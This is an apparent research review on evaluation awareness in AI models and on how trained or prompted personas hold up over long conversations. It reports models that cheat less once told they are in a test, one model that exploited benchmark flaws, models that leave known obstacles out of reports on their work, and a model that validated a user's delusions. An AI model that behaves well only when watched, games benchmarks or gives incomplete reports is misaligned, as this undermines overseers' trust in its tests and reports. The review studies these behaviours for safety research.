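OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra had, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. If the newer model behaves better when it recognises a test, equal scores could hide worse behaviour when it doesn't. OpenAI had already cautioned, in the change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

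Knowing that a model recognises tests isn't enough to know how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic's auditors judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test had shaped some choice the model made. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

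One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that added a line to a honeypot saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated on most of the other honeypots, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. The added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. However, if the model already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the difference understates how much its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested.

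On the context view, a trait could also depend on whether somebody is checking the model's responses. Developers can add tools or long conversations to the training data, but this feature is unusually hard to vary because every rewarded response has been checked and every measurement of the result is a test. Tests that resemble real use closely enough would help, as would tracking how models behave after release.

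Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a model that recognises a test will usually behave better, if anything. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is the failure the coding agent's user has to worry about, and it appeared in models that did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

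## Whether a trained persona holds over long conversations and reworded questions

A coding agent usually reports on its work at the end of a session, after hundreds of messages, files and test results. Even if its candour carries over from chat to tool use, that candour could weaken by the time the agent has to report the four failed tests. The same could happen to a chat assistant when the poet comes back forty messages later, still hoping for praise.

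Some researchers measure stability by rewording or reordering questions to see whether the answers change. Others look at behaviour late in a long conversation, or compare a model's descriptions of itself with its actions. A model can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another.

Only experiments on the default persona or on fine-tuned traits can show whether the effects of training last. Many experiments instead assign a persona in the system prompt, such as a sarcastic assistant or a depressed patient, and check whether the model keeps to it. If the model goes back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, the prompt has lost some of its influence, but the default persona that post-training put into the weights may still be stable.

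### Reworded and reordered questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models. The models rated 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", from 1 to 5. The researchers presented the statements one at a time, in 250 random orders, and kept the earlier statements and ratings in the conversation. They turned off the randomness in the models' answers so that differences would come from the order of the statements.

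Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that rated a statement 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.3. So would a model that rated it 1 in almost every order but 5 in about one out of 180. The jump from 1 to 5 would be much more worrying in a deployed model, but the standard deviation doesn't distinguish the two cases.

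Rewording the statements caused even more variation than reordering them in models above 50 billion parameters. Letting models reason before they answered also tended to increase variation, apparently because they produced different justifications each time. Keeping the earlier questions in the context made large models more consistent and small ones less consistent. *CAPE*, by Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, found in tests of seven models that conversation history made answers more consistent. Some of that consistency may come from models imitating their own earlier answers, which wouldn't require a stable character.

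Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. This claim goes beyond their evidence, because rating oneself as talkative involves little decision-making, and they acknowledge that self-reports may not capture how models act.

Post-training seems to make models' self-descriptions steadier. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using several system prompts and levels of randomness. The post-trained models' answers varied 40% less on the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits such as agreeableness, and 45% less on self-regulation.

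But steadier answers can still be wrong, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly stable. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labelled with its writer's Big Five traits. The models' questionnaire answers then varied 15–33% less. The researchers also asked each model to show each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on the five traits. No fine-tuned model matched more than two complete profiles, and chance would give about one. The best result was three, from a model before fine-tuning.

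### What models say about themselves and what they do

Han and colleagues next tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour. In people, for example, better self-regulation goes with taking fewer risks. The researchers gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

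Only about 24% of the links between models' self-rated traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

This is fairly good evidence against using human personality tests to predict what a model will do. It is weaker evidence that models' self-descriptions are wrong, because a model's traits could be real but combine differently from a person's. The scores for individual models also depend on differences between repeated runs, so a model with a perfectly steady character would produce almost no differences to correlate.

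In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues assigned personas by prompt and tested whether they could detect the persona from the model's answers. When the prompt asked for an agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by only 1.03. Results varied somewhat with how the prompt was written, but the prompts consistently changed self-descriptions much more than behaviour.

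This resembles a surface style, but the finding applies only to prompted personas. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which self-reports did match behaviour, including one by Betley and colleagues on behaviours learned through fine-tuning.

What a model says about itself can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms over 18 turns of neutral conversation. When the assigned symptoms were strong, the models' ratings of their own symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18. Over the same turns, ratings by three observer models, which saw only the conversation, fell by 3.5 points. The observer models' scores had agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of shorter texts. Asking a model late in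 a conversation whether it is still in character is therefore a poor check.

### Prompted personas over long conversations

Early work on drift studied instructions in a prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) used system prompts such as "Always reply in French" and measured how much of a later reply was in French. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that study found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

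Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested prompted personas over much longer conversations. They gave three models the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages. Each model responded to the scripts with no persona, with a sarcastic persona and with a cold, impersonal persona. Another model scored the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as empathy and inappropriateness. The table shows the average distance between a persona's scores and the same model's scores with no persona.

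| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Every persona moved towards the default, although Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed. The models saw only a sliding window of the conversation, which may have contributed to the drift.

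This is encouraging for a trained persona, because the models moved back towards the manner that post-training gave them, despite a system prompt that specified a different one. They moved back further in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment. A developer who had trained candour into the default persona might welcome a similar return after a user asked for flattery.

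Prompted personas don't always fade. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of the five models tested.

### What moves the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the default persona directly, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. They then computed a direction from the roles to the default persona:

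$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activity when the model answers as itself, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles. A response's position along the assistant axis, $v$, measures how close the model is to its default persona. Pushing the models' activity away from the default end made them more likely to take on other identities, so activity along the axis affects their behaviour.

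Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user and no system prompt. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one case, when a user developing a theory of AI sentience mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

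These results suggest that the persona depends more on what the user is currently asking for than on how long the conversation has run. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. After a user had made Qwen play a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the default range, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

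Models were more likely to answer a harmful question after a response far from the default, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance doesn't fully predict harmful behaviour, because models playing the demon gave more harmful answers than models playing the angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the default.

To keep models near the default, Lu and colleagues adjusted their activity $h$ whenever its position along the axis fell below a threshold $\tau$:

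$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the method adds 2 units in the direction of the default. If the position is already 7, it changes nothing. The method reduced harmful responses to prompts that assigned dangerous personas by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. It corrects the model from outside, so this result doesn't show that training alone could do the same. The experiments also used simulated users and didn't test models trained to reason.

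Coding conversations kept these models near their default, but those conversations were short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested default personas in real coding sessions with up to thousands of steps. At different points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements. They compared each answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

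After one long session, 17 of 23 models differed from the filler condition by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like they sounded. Typically, a model would name Python as its favourite programming language instead of denying that it had preferences. The shift usually appeared early and didn't grow steadily. Most of the models were reading a transcript that Claude had produced, so this wasn't drift in their own work. In a larger test with 57 sessions, judges from different model families disagreed even about the direction of the average change. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

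The questions were about manner and self-description, so these results don't show whether a coding agent becomes less candid about failed tests. The evidence on fine-tuned characters is also limited, because Maiya and colleagues' "Tell me more" test added only one turn, and none of the long-conversation experiments above used a model deliberately trained to have a new character.

### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

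If a persona drifts in long conversations, developers can train on long conversations. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which played a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy according to a persona in its prompt. They defined several measures of consistency, including these two:

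$$C_{\text{persona}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the persona prompt, $r_t$ is the model's $t$-th line out of $T$, and $J$ is 1 if a judge model finds two texts consistent and 0 if not. The first measure compares every line with the persona. The second gives a line no credit if it contradicts any earlier line.

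Reinforcement learning on the persona measure raised it by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and did better than supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks. The abstract describes this as reducing inconsistency by over 55%, but only the chat partner's gain is that large, and a percentage gain in consistency differs from a percentage drop in inconsistency. For example, a rise in consistency from 0.62 to 0.98 is a gain of 58%, but inconsistency falls from 0.38 to 0.02, a drop of about 95%.

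Training on whole conversations differs from training on single prompts partly because it includes later turns, where the model responds with its own earlier remarks in context. This makes the model less likely to learn to show a trait only in new conversations, but adding long conversations to an ordinary training set would have the same effect.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained only on the persona measure, which compares each line separately with a fixed description. Their method is therefore closer to pairing varied prompts with a uniform trait than to rewarding agreement between lines, although reinforcement learning can also reward an early remark that makes it easier to stay in character later. A reward for agreement would depend on how the responses relate to each other, so a model could be rewarded for either of two opinions about a poem, as long as it kept to one.

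The training changed the weights, but the personas still came from prompts. The model probably learned to keep to whatever persona it was assigned. This could be both useful and harmful, because a model that is better at staying in character as a depressed patient might also be better at staying in character as a broker of insider information.

### When a persona should change

The simulated patients tended to recover after a few kind words, which is unrealistic. But a patient who improved slowly over sixty turns would also move away from the persona in the prompt, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise such justified changes. As with consistency training, a fixed target trains the model to treat whatever happens in the conversation as irrelevant.

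A change in persona is appropriate when the conversation contains a reason for it. For example, some of the messages that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the default were requests to write in a particular voice, and a model that writes in that voice is doing what the user asked.

The shift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions is harder to justify because the models were not responding to a reason in the particular session. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had comparable effects. Saying "Python" is harmless, but researchers could use the same comparison to detect a more serious change.

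A researcher could test for a loss of candour by taking a coding session in which four tests failed and copying it just before the agent writes its final report. One copy would keep the full history, another would contain only the test results, and a third would replace the unrelated history with filler. A candid agent should report the four failures in all three. In a fourth copy, the project's history would show that the team had removed the feature those tests covered, and the report should mention the removal.
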